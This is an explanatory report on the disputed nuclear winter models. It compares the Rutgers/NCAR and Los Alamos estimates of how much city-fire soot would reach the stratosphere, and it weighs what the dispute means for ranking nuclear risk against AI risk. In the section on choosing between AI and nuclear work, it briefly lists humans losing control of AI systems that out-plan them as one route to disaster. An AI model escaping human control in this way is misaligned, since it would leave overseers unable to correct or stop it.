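# Disputed nuclear winter models and the comparison of AI and nuclear existential risk

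## The dispute and why it bears on AI and nuclear priorities

Nuclear winter is a severe cooling of the Earth's surface, lasting months to years, that would follow if the fires of a nuclear war put enough soot into the upper atmosphere to dim the sun. Soot, which climate scientists often call black carbon, consists of the dark particles in smoke that absorb sunlight. Ross (2025) notes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers largely agree that a large amount of smoke at high altitude would cool the whole planet. They disagree about whether burning cities would send much smoke that high, and their estimates for the same war differ by more than a factor of ten.

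Both camps have modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's cities. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007) put 5 million tonnes of soot into their climate model at the height where airliners fly. The Earth's surface cooled by 1.25°C on average for several years, and half a degree of that cooling remained after a decade. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, simulated the fires and found that nearly all the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out. None of their runs produced a nuclear winter. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress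 ordered, 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 km in their simulations, less than a twentieth of what Robock's team assumed.

The Los Alamos group also ran its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed high in the atmosphere and got cooling similar to the earlier result, so the two groups largely agree on how the climate would respond to that soot. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, compared the Los Alamos work with a 2014 study from the other group and traced the difference to how each group treats the source of the soot and the kind of fire a bombed city would have.

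### From the war to the long-term loss

Between the decision to fight and any lasting harm to humanity lies a chain of events, and researchers have to estimate every link.

A nuclear winter estimate starts with who fights and how many weapons they use. Toon, Turco and colleagues, who devised the hundred-weapon scenario, regard the type and scale of the conflict as the main unknowns in the subject (*Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, 2007). The estimate then depends on the targets, because a city centre has far more to burn than a missile silo in open country. Researchers call the mass of burnable material per unit of ground area the fuel load, and usually measure it in grams per square centimetre (1 g/cm² is 10 kg per square metre).

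The explosion's flash ignites whatever it reaches with enough energy, and the blast wave that follows breaks buildings open and starts more fires in the wreckage. If there is enough fuel and the weather allows, the separate fires may merge into a firestorm, a mass fire over a wide area that draws in air from all sides and sends up one strong column of smoke. Where fuel is sparser, the National Academies expect something closer to a fire front pushed along by the wind.

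The amount of soot a fire gives off depends on what burns. Toon and colleagues used figures of about 10 grams of soot per kilogram of wood burned and about 80 grams per kilogram of plastic. Researchers measure the total in teragrams (Tg), each equal to a million tonnes.

How long smoke stays in the atmosphere depends on how high it rises. In the lowest layer, the troposphere, rain and settling remove particles within days or weeks. The next layer, the stratosphere, starts at roughly 9 to 17 km, depending on latitude. Particles stay there for years because no rain falls and the air, which gets warmer with height, hardly mixes vertically. Smoke can reach the stratosphere by lofting. The fire's heat lifts it first, and later sunlight heats the soot, which warms the air around it and rises with that air.

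Soot in the stratosphere blocks sunlight. Land cools quickly, the oceans cool more slowly, and rainfall declines. Crops then get less warmth and a shorter growing season. The death toll depends on food stocks, trade and what governments do. Whether humanity recovers depends on the resources and knowledge the survivors still have.

For the early links the arithmetic is plain multiplication. The National Academies recommend a formula that scientists first used for forest fires, and with two more terms it covers the soot that matters here:

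soot in the stratosphere = N × A × F × C × S × H

N is the number of weapons, A the area that each one burns, F the fuel load, C the fraction of the fuel that burns, S the mass of soot per mass of burned fuel, and H the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. Values from Toon and colleagues illustrate the calculation. They assumed that each weapon burns 13 km², as at Hiroshima, and that there are 11 tonnes of fuel per inhabitant. At an illustrative density of 10,000 people per square kilometre, the fuel load is 11 g/cm², or about 1.4 Tg of fuel per weapon. If all of it burns, and 1.6% of its mass becomes soot that escapes the fire's own rain, one weapon produces about 0.023 Tg of soot and a hundred produce 2.3 Tg. Doubling the population density doubles these amounts. If H is about 6%, as the Los Alamos figures imply (0.20 to 0.24 Tg out of 3.7 Tg produced), only 0.14 Tg of the 2.3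 Tg reaches the stratosphere.

Errors multiply in the same way. If five of these factors are each uncertain by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be off by a factor of nearly five. If all five err in the same direction, it will be off by a factor of 32.

The errors are probably not independent. A heavier fuel load produces more soot and a hotter fire, which lifts the soot higher, so a mistake about fuel may distort estimates of both the amount of soot and its height. Later in the chain, the effect of smoke stops being proportional to its amount, because more smoke adds little once most of the sunlight is blocked. But the National Academies judge that uncertainty only grows from one end of the chain to the other. A very small value early in the chain also limits everything after it, so with almost no soot high in the atmosphere, cold would not cause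 worldwide crop failure, however fragile the food trade may be.

### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

Writers on these risks use several terms for the final outcome, and the differences matter a good deal in comparisons with AI. A global catastrophe is an event that does enormous harm worldwide, but ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, points out that the term has no single precise definition. One proposed threshold is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation, which studies such risks, uses the death of 10% of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people. Forecasting studies often use the 10% threshold too.

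Extinction means that nobody is left, or too few people to sustain themselves and reproduce, so defining it requires no threshold. Existential catastrophes include extinction and outcomes in which people survive but humanity permanently loses most of its potential, for instance through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

A famine that killed two billion people would be a global catastrophe, many times deadlier than any war in history. It would also leave about six billion people alive, and whether it counted as existential would depend on what happened over the following centuries. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats.

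### Four decades of argument

Paul Crutzen and John Birks raised the subject in 1982 with an estimate of the smoke from burning forests. *Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983) added burning cities and gave the effect its name. Its main scenario was a 5,000-megaton war between the superpowers. According to the National Academies, this scenario produced about 225 Tg of smoke, 30% of it soot, and lowered Northern Hemisphere land temperatures to about −23°C. Turco and colleagues warned that long exposure to cold, darkness and radioactivity could seriously threaten survivors of the war.

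The astronomer Carl Sagan, one of the paper's five authors, published an essay the same year urging the nuclear powers to cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their existing size, below any level that could set off a climatic catastrophe (Sagan, 1983). The paper started what *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Johns Hopkins APL, 2024) describes as a fierce debate among scientists and policymakers for the rest of the decade.

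Sagan's best-known opponent was Edward Teller, a nuclear physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. According to Ross, Sagan reasoned that even an unanswered first strike would endanger the attacker, because smoke from the enemy's cities would cool the attacker's own farmland. Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer" but did not deny that cooling might follow a nuclear war. He argued only that too much was unknown to predict how the climate would respond. Even if the two had agreed on every published number, they could still have disagreed about what a government should do about a danger of unknown size.

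Estimates meanwhile became milder. The 1983 paper estimated that temperatures in the middle of continents would fall by as much as 35°C, before allowing for the warmth of the oceans. A 1985 review by the National Research Council put the drop at 10 to 20°C, with smoke ranging from 20 to 650 Tg depending on the scenario. In June 1986 Thompson and Schneider (1986) published *Nuclear winter reappraised*. That November, Joyce Penner of Livermore examined the factors behind the smoke estimates in *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (Penner 1986). She found the published values so far apart that they allowed either minor or massive effects on climate. A column in Science Musings (1986) gives some of Penner's reasons for suspecting overestimates: burned areas overlap when weapons explode close together, and targets such as airports lie at the edge of cities, where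 there is less to burn. By 1990 the five original authors had lowered their own cooling estimates, as Browne (1990) reported in *Nuclear winter theorists pull back*. Then the Cold War ended, and few people worked on the question for nearly two decades.

Some of the same people, including Toon, Turco and Robock, helped revive the theory in 2007, but with a far smaller war and longer-lasting soot. A hundred 15-kiloton weapons make 1.5 megatons, less than a three-thousandth of the 1983 baseline, yet they produced 5 Tg of soot, about a fourteenth of the baseline amount. This is because Toon's team aimed small weapons at the most crowded districts, while large weapons spread their fires over thinly built suburbs and countryside. Robock and colleagues explain that earlier modellers had either fixed the height of the smoke or used models whose atmosphere stopped too low, so the smoke could not rise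 as sunlight heated it and vanished too soon. With that rise included, a smaller amount of soot lasted much longer, and Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, calculated that the surface would stay cooler for more than 25 years.

Scientists at the weapons laboratories returned to the subject about a decade later, and the old division reappeared. Ross observes that university and civilian government researchers mostly find severe effects, while those at Los Alamos and Livermore mostly doubt them. He suggests that the laboratories' interest in a strong nuclear posture has shaped their judgement, and he plainly sides with the university scientists. The pattern is real, but it is not evidence about how high smoke rises. It is a reason to check both sides' assumptions closely, since many of the university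 researchers want disarmament.

### The weapons that exist now

The world's nuclear arsenals have also shrunk, from at least 65,000 warheads at their peak in the 1980s to an estimated 12,187 in January 2026. About 9,745 of the warheads in 2026 were in military stockpiles for potential use. The nuclear states had deployed 4,012 of these with missiles and aircraft, and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads on high alert. The 2026 figures come from *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that makes the standard yearly count.

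The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) attributes this entirely to Russia and the United States dismantling retired warheads. Usable stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year. Russia and the United States own almost 86% of all warheads, and New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range forces, expired in February 2026.

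SIPRI (2026) estimates that India has 190 warheads and Pakistan has 170. When Toon's team chose fifty weapons a side, that was about all of Pakistan's arsenal, but it is now less than a third of either country's. The two countries fought a brief conflict in May 2025, in which India struck air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both governments took steps to avoid escalation.

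### What someone choosing between AI and nuclear work needs to know

Charitable funders, researchers picking a field and officials with small budgets sometimes have to choose between working on nuclear war and working on AI. The case for prioritizing AI rests on several possible routes to disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists three: AI could make warfare more destructive or help a crisis escalate, it could speed up dangerous science, or people could lose control of systems that plan better than they do. Writers connect loss of control most directly with extinction, and many leading AI researchers think such a loss is highly unlikely. The two risks also overlap, since a crisis that AI helped escalate could end in nuclear war.

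One can roughly compare AI and nuclear risk by multiplying four estimates for each: the chance of the triggering event, the chance that it leads to the outcome one wants to avoid, the size of the loss, and the share of the risk that a given amount of work would remove. The soot dispute affects the second estimate for nuclear risk, the chance that a nuclear war leads to that outcome.

How much the dispute matters to the comparison depends on which losses a person counts. Toon and colleagues expect the blasts and fires of their India–Pakistan war to kill about as many people as the Second World War did, even without any climate effects. Someone who wants to prevent deaths in this century would therefore have strong reasons to work on nuclear risk even if the Los Alamos group is right. But according to ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, the most credible way for a nuclear war to become a global catastrophe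 is a nuclear winter that ruins harvests in countries that took no part in the fighting. For someone concerned mainly with extinction or permanent collapse, a tenfold cut in the chance of such a winter would remove most of the nuclear risk from the comparison and leave most of the AI risk unchanged. Whether that would reverse a ranking depends on how much the two causes differ on other factors.

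## The case that city fires would cool the whole planet

The scientists who expect a nuclear war to cause a nuclear winter work mainly at Rutgers University, the University of Colorado and the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). Alan Robock, Brian Toon, Michael Mills, Charles Bardeen and Joshua Coupe have written most of the recent papers, often together. They argue that burning cities would give off millions of tonnes of soot, that sunlight would lift it into the stratosphere even where the fires did not, and that it would stay there long enough to cool the surface for years.

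### How much soot a burning city gives off

Nobody has surveyed everything that can burn in the world's big cities, so Toon and colleagues estimated it from population. They divided the ground around each explosion into small cells and took the number of people in each cell from a population database. They then calculated each cell's fuel load by assuming the same mass of fuel per person, counting fuel in homes, offices, shops and depots. The rest of the calculation follows the formula given earlier, but stops at the soot left after rain caused by the fire has washed some out.

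Their figure of 11 tonnes of fuel per person comes from an inventory of the developed world around 1980, which listed about 11,400 Tg of wood, petroleum products, plastics and asphalt roofing for 1.1 billion people. Other researchers' surveys of land use and typical buildings in US cities imply between 8.7 and 17 tonnes per person, so the figure has some independent support. Wood makes up 83% of the inventory but only about 40% of the soot, because oil, plastic and asphalt produce far more soot per tonne. Overall, about 2% of the burned mass becomes soot, or 1.6% after rain removes a fifth of the soot.

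A hundred fires the size of Hiroshima's would cover 1,300 km². For Hiroshima itself Toon and colleagues used a fuel load of 16 g/cm², which is also what one careful survey found in a part of Hamburg, where bombing set off a firestorm in 1943. With that fuel load the sum runs:

- 100 × 13 km² × 16 g/cm² = 208 Tg of fuel
- 208 Tg × 0.02 = about 4.2 Tg of soot
- 4.2 Tg × 0.8 = about 3.3 Tg left after rain

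At 1 g/cm², the same fires burn only 13 Tg of fuel and make 0.26 Tg of soot before rain removes any. Both fuel loads occur in real cities. A study of San Jose, California, found an average of about 1 g/cm² across the city, which had 1,370 people per square kilometre. The burned districts of Hamburg had about 20,000 people per square kilometre. The soot estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that each side targets the other's most crowded neighbourhoods.

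For the war between India and Pakistan, Toon and colleagues used fuel loads well above 16 g/cm². Their population data gave an average of 35 g/cm² for fifty Indian targets and 28 g/cm² for fifty Pakistani ones, which would produce 3.67 Tg and 2.9 Tg of soot, about 6.6 Tg in total. They concede that some of their choices raise the total. They assume that all the fuel in the burned area burns and that rain removes only a fifth of the soot, and they call both assumptions upper limits. City dwellers in poorer countries also own less combustible material, perhaps half as much as people in rich countries, judging by car ownership, household waste and the use of wood and paper. The published totals don't correct for this. Doing so would cut 6.6 Tg to 3.3 Tg, so the 5 Tg in the standard climate runs lies between the corrected and uncorrected figures. Robock and colleagues give a range of 1 to 5 Tg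 for this war, so their main run uses the top of the range.

However, Indian office buildings hold about as much fuel per floor as British ones, which suggests that a building's contents matter more to its fuel load than whether its walls are wood or concrete. The population method may also underestimate the fuel in city centres. It gives 12 g/cm² for the fifty most crowded targets in the United States, while an earlier study of three typical kinds of American city put the innermost districts at 23, 41 and 63 g/cm².

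The estimate of how much smoke rain removes is based on forest fires. Smoke adds so many particles to a cloud that its water forms droplets too small to fall as rain. Researchers sampled Canadian fire smoke in the stratosphere over Florida a few days after the fires and found roughly the same ratio of particles to carbon monoxide as in smoke close to a fire. Rain removes particles but not carbon monoxide, so little of the smoke can have washed out on the way up. However, city smoke has a different make-up, and Toon's summary for CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), a talk at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes measurements of smoke from burning buildings as "now non-existent".

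Dozens of cities burned in the Second World War, but no nuclear winter followed. Toon and colleagues estimate that the fires of Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki together put perhaps 5% as much smoke into the stratosphere as their hundred-weapon war would. That would have dimmed sunlight by well under 1%, too little for the instruments of the 1940s to detect. If they are right, the lack of a winter after the war is evidence neither for nor against the theory.

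### How the soot would reach the stratosphere and stay there

Heat from the burning city, rather than from the nuclear fireball, lifts most of the smoke. At Hiroshima the fires took about half an hour to become widespread and burned most violently from 11 a.m. to 3 p.m., hours after the explosion. Toon and colleagues estimate that the fires released more than a thousand times as much heat as the bomb. Each square metre gave off about 170 kilowatts, some 130 times the strength of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere.

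The height that smoke from such a fire reaches is harder to estimate. One estimate puts the top of the Hamburg cloud near 9 km. Joyce Penner, the Livermore scientist who doubted the smoke totals of the 1980s, simulated the Hamburg fire with colleagues and got a plume that peaked at 12 km above the flames and 8 km downwind. Toon and colleagues concluded from this and similar work that fires lit by 15-kiloton bombs would usually carry smoke into the upper troposphere, and that the smoke would reach the stratosphere only if the burning area was more than several kilometres in radius.

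Toon's group also pointed out that smoke leaves a rising column at many heights, so much of it stays below the stratosphere even when the top of the plume is well inside it. For the climate model, though, they placed all of the soot between 300 and 150 millibars, roughly 9 to 14 km up. They called this conservative. Robock and colleagues defend the choice on the ground that some Canadian and Australian forest fires have sent smoke straight into the stratosphere. It looks less conservative given the Toon group's own point that smoke also leaves the column lower down.

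The case then relies on self-lofting, in which soot absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises with that air. Volcanic particles mostly scatter sunlight, so they heat the air much less and stay lower. In Robock and colleagues' simulation, the soot climbed almost to the top of the stratosphere, with additional lofting in each hemisphere's summer. Latitude also helped, because India and Pakistan get strong sun all year. Older studies had placed the smoke over Europe, the Soviet Union and the United States, where the sun would have heated it much less in a winter war.

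*Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) cites the August 2017 forest fires in British Columbia as supporting evidence. The fires put a few tenths of a teragram of smoke about 12 km up. Only a few percent of it was soot, roughly a hundredth of a teragram, which is several hundred times less than in the India–Pakistan scenario. Even so, sunlight heated the smoky air by about 7°C, and within weeks it had risen above 20 km. This is good evidence that soot near the stratosphere rises further as sunlight heats it, but it doesn't show how much soot from a burning city would reach 12 km.

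Robock and colleagues tested how much the starting height matters in their model. When they released the 5 Tg of soot around the bottom of the stratosphere, it lasted slightly longer than in the standard run. When they released it 1 to 2 km above the ground, about half disappeared within 15 days, but the other half still rose into the stratosphere. If this is right, a low start would only halve the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere.

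Relying heavily on that result would be unwise. Each cell of the model's grid was more than 400 km across, while real air rises in far narrower currents, and Robock's group acknowledges that such a coarse grid may not represent the lofting properly. In the standard run, they also put all the soot into a single column of cells, which concentrates the heating. Spreading the soot in a band around the globe weakened the lofting a little.

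Soot that rises high enough is hard to remove. Air in the lowest part of the stratosphere can drift sideways into the tropical troposphere within months, and rain there washes out the soot it carries. Air above about 18 km can't leave this way, so soot there comes down only as its particles settle or as the stratosphere's circulation carries it down near the poles, and both processes are slow.

Researchers measure how long particles stay aloft by their e-folding time, the time it takes for the amount to fall to 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting value. Robock and colleagues found an e-folding time of six years for the soot, compared with one year for particles from a typical volcanic eruption and one week for particles in the troposphere. At those rates, 43% of the soot would still be aloft after five years, compared with less than 1% of the volcanic particles. Scientists in the 1980s, whose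 models kept the smoke too low, had assumed about one year for soot too, according to Toon, Robock and Turco (2008) in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*.

### What 5 teragrams would do to the climate

Robock and colleagues used ModelE, a climate model from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, coupled to a full ocean model. They simulated the ten years after a soot release on 15 May three times, each from different starting weather, and compared the average with a 30-year run without soot. The three runs differed little, so chance weather does not explain the cooling.

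In the simulated war, sunlight at the surface fell by as much as 15 watts per square metre, nearly a tenth of the normal amount, and was still down by 7 watts five years later. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which dimmed sunlight more than any other eruption of the 20th century, reduced it by about 4 watts at its peak, and most of that effect had gone after two years.

The cooling averaged 1.25°C but was very uneven. Large parts of North America and Eurasia, including most of the grain regions, cooled by several degrees, because land loses heat faster than the sea. Rainfall dropped by about 10% worldwide, because less water evaporates from a cooler surface. The Asian summer monsoon weakened badly. Northern Eurasia had two unusually mild winters. This also happens after large tropical eruptions, when heating high in the atmosphere strengthens the winds that carry ocean air inland.

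There are decent grounds for trusting the model this far. It had already reproduced the climate's response to the 1912 Katmai eruption in Alaska and the roughly twelve months that volcanic particles stay aloft. When Robock's group replaced the model's full ocean with a much simpler one, the greatest cooling was 1.5°C, not very different from the full-ocean result.

They also ran a case with 1 Tg of soot. After one year, temperature and rainfall had changed about a fifth as much as with 5 Tg, so cooling is roughly proportional to soot for these smaller amounts. The soot had an e-folding time of 3.6 years. If that proportion holds, the roughly 0.2 Tg that rose above 12 km in the Los Alamos simulations would cool the Earth by about 0.05°C, too little to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation.

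Mills and colleagues repeated the 5 Tg experiment with NCAR's climate model. It extends to an altitude of 140 km, compared with 80 km for ModelE, and has thinner layers. It also calculates atmospheric chemistry as well as motion. NCAR's *WACCM Model Simulates Global Environmental Effects of a Regional Nuclear War* describes three runs with soot particles 50 nanometres in radius and another with particles twice that size. Rain could remove soot from the start, and it removed 28% before the soot could rise, leaving about 3.6 Tg.

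The smaller amount of soot nevertheless did more lasting harm. Mills and colleagues calculated an e-folding time of 8.7 years for the soot and the coldest average surface temperatures in a thousand years. The soot lasted longer partly because the model's taller atmosphere let it rise further. The cooler surface also weakened the circulation that moves air up through the tropical stratosphere and down at high latitudes, so the soot took longer to leave. The sky took nearly two decades to clear, and the surface stayed cool even longer because the oceans had lost heat and the larger area of sea ice reflected more sunlight. The hot stratosphere also lost much of its ozone.

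### Wars with larger arsenals

India and Pakistan have far more nuclear weapons than they had in 2007, so Toon, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) revised the scenario in *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India portend regional and global catastrophe*. They imagined a war in 2025 in which Pakistan uses 150 weapons and India 100 against cities, with yields of 15 to 100 kilotons. They estimated that the fires would produce 16 to 36 Tg of soot, three to seven times the older figure. In their model, the soot cooled the surface by 2 to 5°C, and the climate took more than ten years to recover.

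In 2008, Toon and colleagues modelled a war involving Russia, the United States and their allies, based on the arsenals that a 2002 arms treaty would allow. In their scenario, Russia fires 1,000 weapons at the United States and 200 each at France, Germany, India, Japan, Pakistan and Britain, while the United States fires 1,100 each at Russia and China. They calculated that these 4,400 explosions, of 100 kilotons each, would produce 180 Tg of soot. The nuclear states together now have slightly fewer than 4,400 warheads deployed, but more than enough in their stockpiles to make up the difference.

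The larger war's 180 Tg of soot comes from burning a very large area with relatively little fuel per unit of area. Toon's group scaled up Hiroshima's burned area in proportion to yield, so each weapon burns 86.6 km² and together they burn about 380,000 km², an area larger than Germany. If soot equals 1.6% of the fuel burned, the average fuel load is only about 3 g/cm², roughly a tenth of what the group assumed for the Indian and Pakistani targets. A few crowded places still account for much of the total. Of the soot from 2,000 explosions in China, the first 510 would produce half, and a single US submarine with 144 warheads could produce about 23 Tg by attacking Chinese cities.

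Toon and colleagues compared part of this estimate with work from the late 1980s by Brian Bush, Richard Small and others, who assessed 3,030 military and industrial targets in the United States one by one and estimated 37 Tg of smoke. Toon's group converts that to about 21 Tg of soot. Their own modeled attack on American cities produces 28 Tg from a somewhat larger burned area. The similar results give some support to the fuel estimates, but they do not test the figure for soot per kilogram of fuel, because the conversion uses Toon's own method.

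Coupe and colleagues rounded the 180 Tg down to 150 Tg to allow for more rain, and spread it over the United States and Russia during one week in May, again between 300 and 150 millibars. They ran NCAR's model only once, reasoning that the effect of a shock this large would far exceed natural variation, and compared the result with a 2007 ModelE run that used the same tonnage.

In both models, the Earth cooled by about 9°C at worst. In NCAR's model, less than 40% of the usual sunlight reached the ground for three years. Much of North America and Eurasia was more than 20°C colder than normal in summer, and in Iowa the daily low rose above freezing only once in two years. Fifteen years after the war, the world was still 0.5 to 1°C colder than before.

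The new run also addressed a doubt about the older ones, which kept soot particles at a fixed size. Coupe and colleagues let the particles stick together, and the clumps fell out faster. The soot's e-folding time was 3.5 years, compared with 4.6 in ModelE, and less than 2 Tg remained after ten years, compared with 19 Tg in ModelE. Clumping shortened the winter but did not make its first years milder, because the larger particles blocked light better.

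The two models agree less closely than their matching 9°C results suggest. Soot in the older run absorbed less than half as much sunlight per gram, because Robock's group had tried to allow for dust and other material in the smoke. NCAR's model cooled less for a given loss of sunlight, which partly cancels that difference. But 150 Tg of soot blocks most of the sunlight under either set of assumptions, and it is hard to see how a climate model could then fail to produce a severe winter.

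### What the climate models agree on, and what they take as given

Much of this work comes from one circle of co-authors, so results from other groups are useful. Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues at the University of Exeter used the UK Earth System Model to simulate a nuclear war near the Ukraine–Russia border in *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (npj Clean Air, 2026). In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, Russia by about 5°C and the United States by about 4°C, and rainfall over mid-latitude croplands fell by about 40%. The climate disruption would last about six years, according to the university's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*.

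| Simulated war | Climate model | Soot put in | Where it starts | Cooling | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 2007 | ModelE | 5 Tg | 9–14 km | 1.25°C worldwide | soot e-folding time 6 years |
| India–Pakistan, 2014 | NCAR | 5 Tg | upper troposphere | coldest in 1,000 years | soot e-folding time 8.7 years |
| US–Russia, 2019 | NCAR, with clumping soot | 150 Tg | 9–14 km | about 9°C worldwide | soot e-folding time 3.5 years |
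| Ukraine–Russia, 2026 | UK Earth System Model | 5 Tg | stratosphere | about 1°C in the Northern Hemisphere, first year | climate disrupted for about 6 years |

Three climate models from different institutions produce similar results for 5 Tg of soot, and the Los Alamos group's own run with that amount came close to them. This agreement is strong evidence about how the climate would respond to a given mass of soot high in the atmosphere. How long the soot would stay there varies between the models by a factor of about two, but it stays for years in all of them.

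In every row of the table, the researchers chose the tonnage and height of the soot as inputs to the climate model. Coupe and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the climate would respond strongly only if a great deal of smoke got that high.

The Exeter study does not supply an independent estimate of the soot either, because the supplement to *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* justifies the 5 Tg with the 11 tonnes of fuel per person from Toon's 2007 paper. The supplement applies that figure to the 70% of the border region's 30 million people who live in towns. It assumes that 4% of the burned fuel becomes soot, which is twice Toon's share, and that the bombs would ignite areas holding between 30% and 70% of the region's urban fuel. The result is 1.4 to 7.1 Tg, with uncertainties that the Exeter group calls large.

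The soot estimate depends mostly on where the fuel is assumed to be. For its calculation of radioactive fallout, the same supplement spaces a hundred 15-kiloton explosions evenly across the region, which averages 49 people per square kilometre. If each explosion burned 13 km², as at Hiroshima, these evenly spaced fires would consume the fuel of about 64,000 people and produce about 0.02 Tg of soot, even at the higher 4% rate. Reaching 5 Tg would require nearly every weapon to hit a crowded city, which fits poorly with the frontline war that the Exeter group describes.

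More recent studies make the same assumption about the height of the smoke. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, vary the amount of smoke but again release it between 300 and 150 millibars. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) builds on earlier simulations with 5 and 150 Tg of soot. Such papers can teach us a good deal about the effects of soot in the stratosphere, but they are not evidence that it would get there. In 2007, Toon and colleagues had already asked for simulations of city fires a few kilometres across to find out how high the smoke would rise.

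## The case that too little soot would reach the stratosphere

The Los Alamos scientists doubt that a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs could put several million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. In a conference poster, *A Preliminary Examination of the Injection of Soot into the Stratosphere*, Reisner (2015) pointed out that burning cities would give off a great deal of soot, but the effect on climate depends mainly on the fraction that reaches the stratosphere. The group's case still rests on this point. Jon Reisner and his colleagues tried to calculate that fraction from the physics of the fire.

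### From the fireball to the global climate

For *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, published in 2018, the group modelled the explosion, then the fires, then the whole Earth, feeding the results of each model into the next. According to Hess, they were reluctant to simulate burning a foreign city because they work at a weapons laboratory, so they used a generic suburb of Atlanta, Georgia, for which they had data on buildings, vegetation and fuel. The simulated area was 10 km by 10 km, with a fuel load of about 1 g/cm².

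The simulated 15-kiloton weapon exploded 324 metres above the ground, about half the height of the Hiroshima explosion. Air rose at around 100 metres per second, and after three and a half minutes the fireball's cloud was levelling off near 13 km. In nuclear tests, clouds from bombs of this size reached 10 to 13 km. The simulated cloud rose high enough to matter for the climate but carried little soot, presumably because the fires had only just started.

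The group simulated the fires with HIGRAD-FIRETEC, a Los Alamos program that combines a model of air flow with a model of burning. They lit 400,000 points, which merged into one mass fire with strong inward winds and little outward spread. In one version, the blast reduced the central buildings to rubble, which smouldered for lack of oxygen inside a ring of flame. In the other, the buildings stayed up and burned, producing a fiercer fire and a stronger plume. The group treated this second version as the worst case and concentrated on it.

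The program does not simulate how soot forms, so the group assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel turned into soot. The National Academies equate this to 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, fifty times the figure Toon's group uses. On that assumption, a hundred such fires would emit about 3.7 Tg of soot. The group simulated 40 minutes of fire in dry, stable air, and most of the soot stayed below 9 km.

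Reisner's team put this soot into the global climate model that Mills and colleagues had used, at the heights the fire simulation had produced. Rain removed 78% of the low-lying soot within two months. In Mills's runs, 60 to 70% of the soot had reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. The change in global temperature stood out from natural variation for only the first few years, and the loss of sunlight for about five years. The temperature changes were concentrated in the far north, where there is little farmland.

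The group's comparison run started with 5 Tg of soot in the upper troposphere and reproduced the cooling found in the earlier studies. The soot in that run had an e-folding time of 8.4 years, compared with 4.2 years for the soot from the simulated fires. The group used the same climate model in both cases, so the different outcomes must come from the amount of soot and its starting height.

However, if nearly all of the 3.7 Tg started below 9 km and rain removed 78% of it, about 0.8 Tg was still in the air two months later. Soot seldom lasts that long in the troposphere, so sunlight had probably lifted most of it into the stratosphere. This is about four times the 0.20 to 0.24 Tg that started above 12 km. At the cooling per teragram in Robock's runs, it would lower the global temperature by about 0.2°C, rather than the 0.05°C that the smaller amount implies. Mills's runs kept about 3.6 Tg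 after rain, so on these figures the two groups' climate simulations differ by a factor of four or five in long-lasting soot. The factor would be well above ten only if the 3.7 Tg is itself a large overestimate, as Reisner's group believes.

### Whether 3.7 Tg is an upper bound

Real fires turn only a small part of their fuel into soot. Based on observations of burning vegetation, Reisner's group thinks its own assumption overstates the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. In 2023 Reisner and Eunmo Koo of Los Alamos, with Alexander Brown of Sandia National Laboratories, suggested that 2.5% of the mass of a typical mix of urban fuels becomes smoke. That would reduce the 3.7 Tg to about 0.09 Tg. The National Academies judge that with soot yields measured in real fires, the climate effect in the 2018 study would have been negligible, and most likely indistinguishable from natural variation.

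But the calculation is an upper bound only for the fuel that burned in the simulation, and very little fuel burned. If each kilogram of burned fuel became a kilogram of soot, the hundred fires consumed about 3.7 Tg of fuel. In Toon and colleagues' estimate, a hundred fires consume about 410 Tg. The soot totals are similar, at 3.7 Tg and 6.6 Tg, despite this hundredfold difference in fuel burned. The two groups' figures for soot per kilogram of fuel are now fairly close, at 2.5% for all smoke and Toon's 2% for soot alone.

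The 2018 study's assumption that all the burned fuel turns to soot adds soot to the plume without adding the heat that lifts it. At 18.6 megajoules per kilogram, the standard value for dry wood, and with a burning area of 13 km², the study's fires gave off roughly 22 kilowatts per square metre over 40 minutes. Toon and colleagues estimated about 170 kilowatts per square metre for Hiroshima. The study therefore overstated the soot in the plume but may have understated how high a fire in a dense city would carry it.

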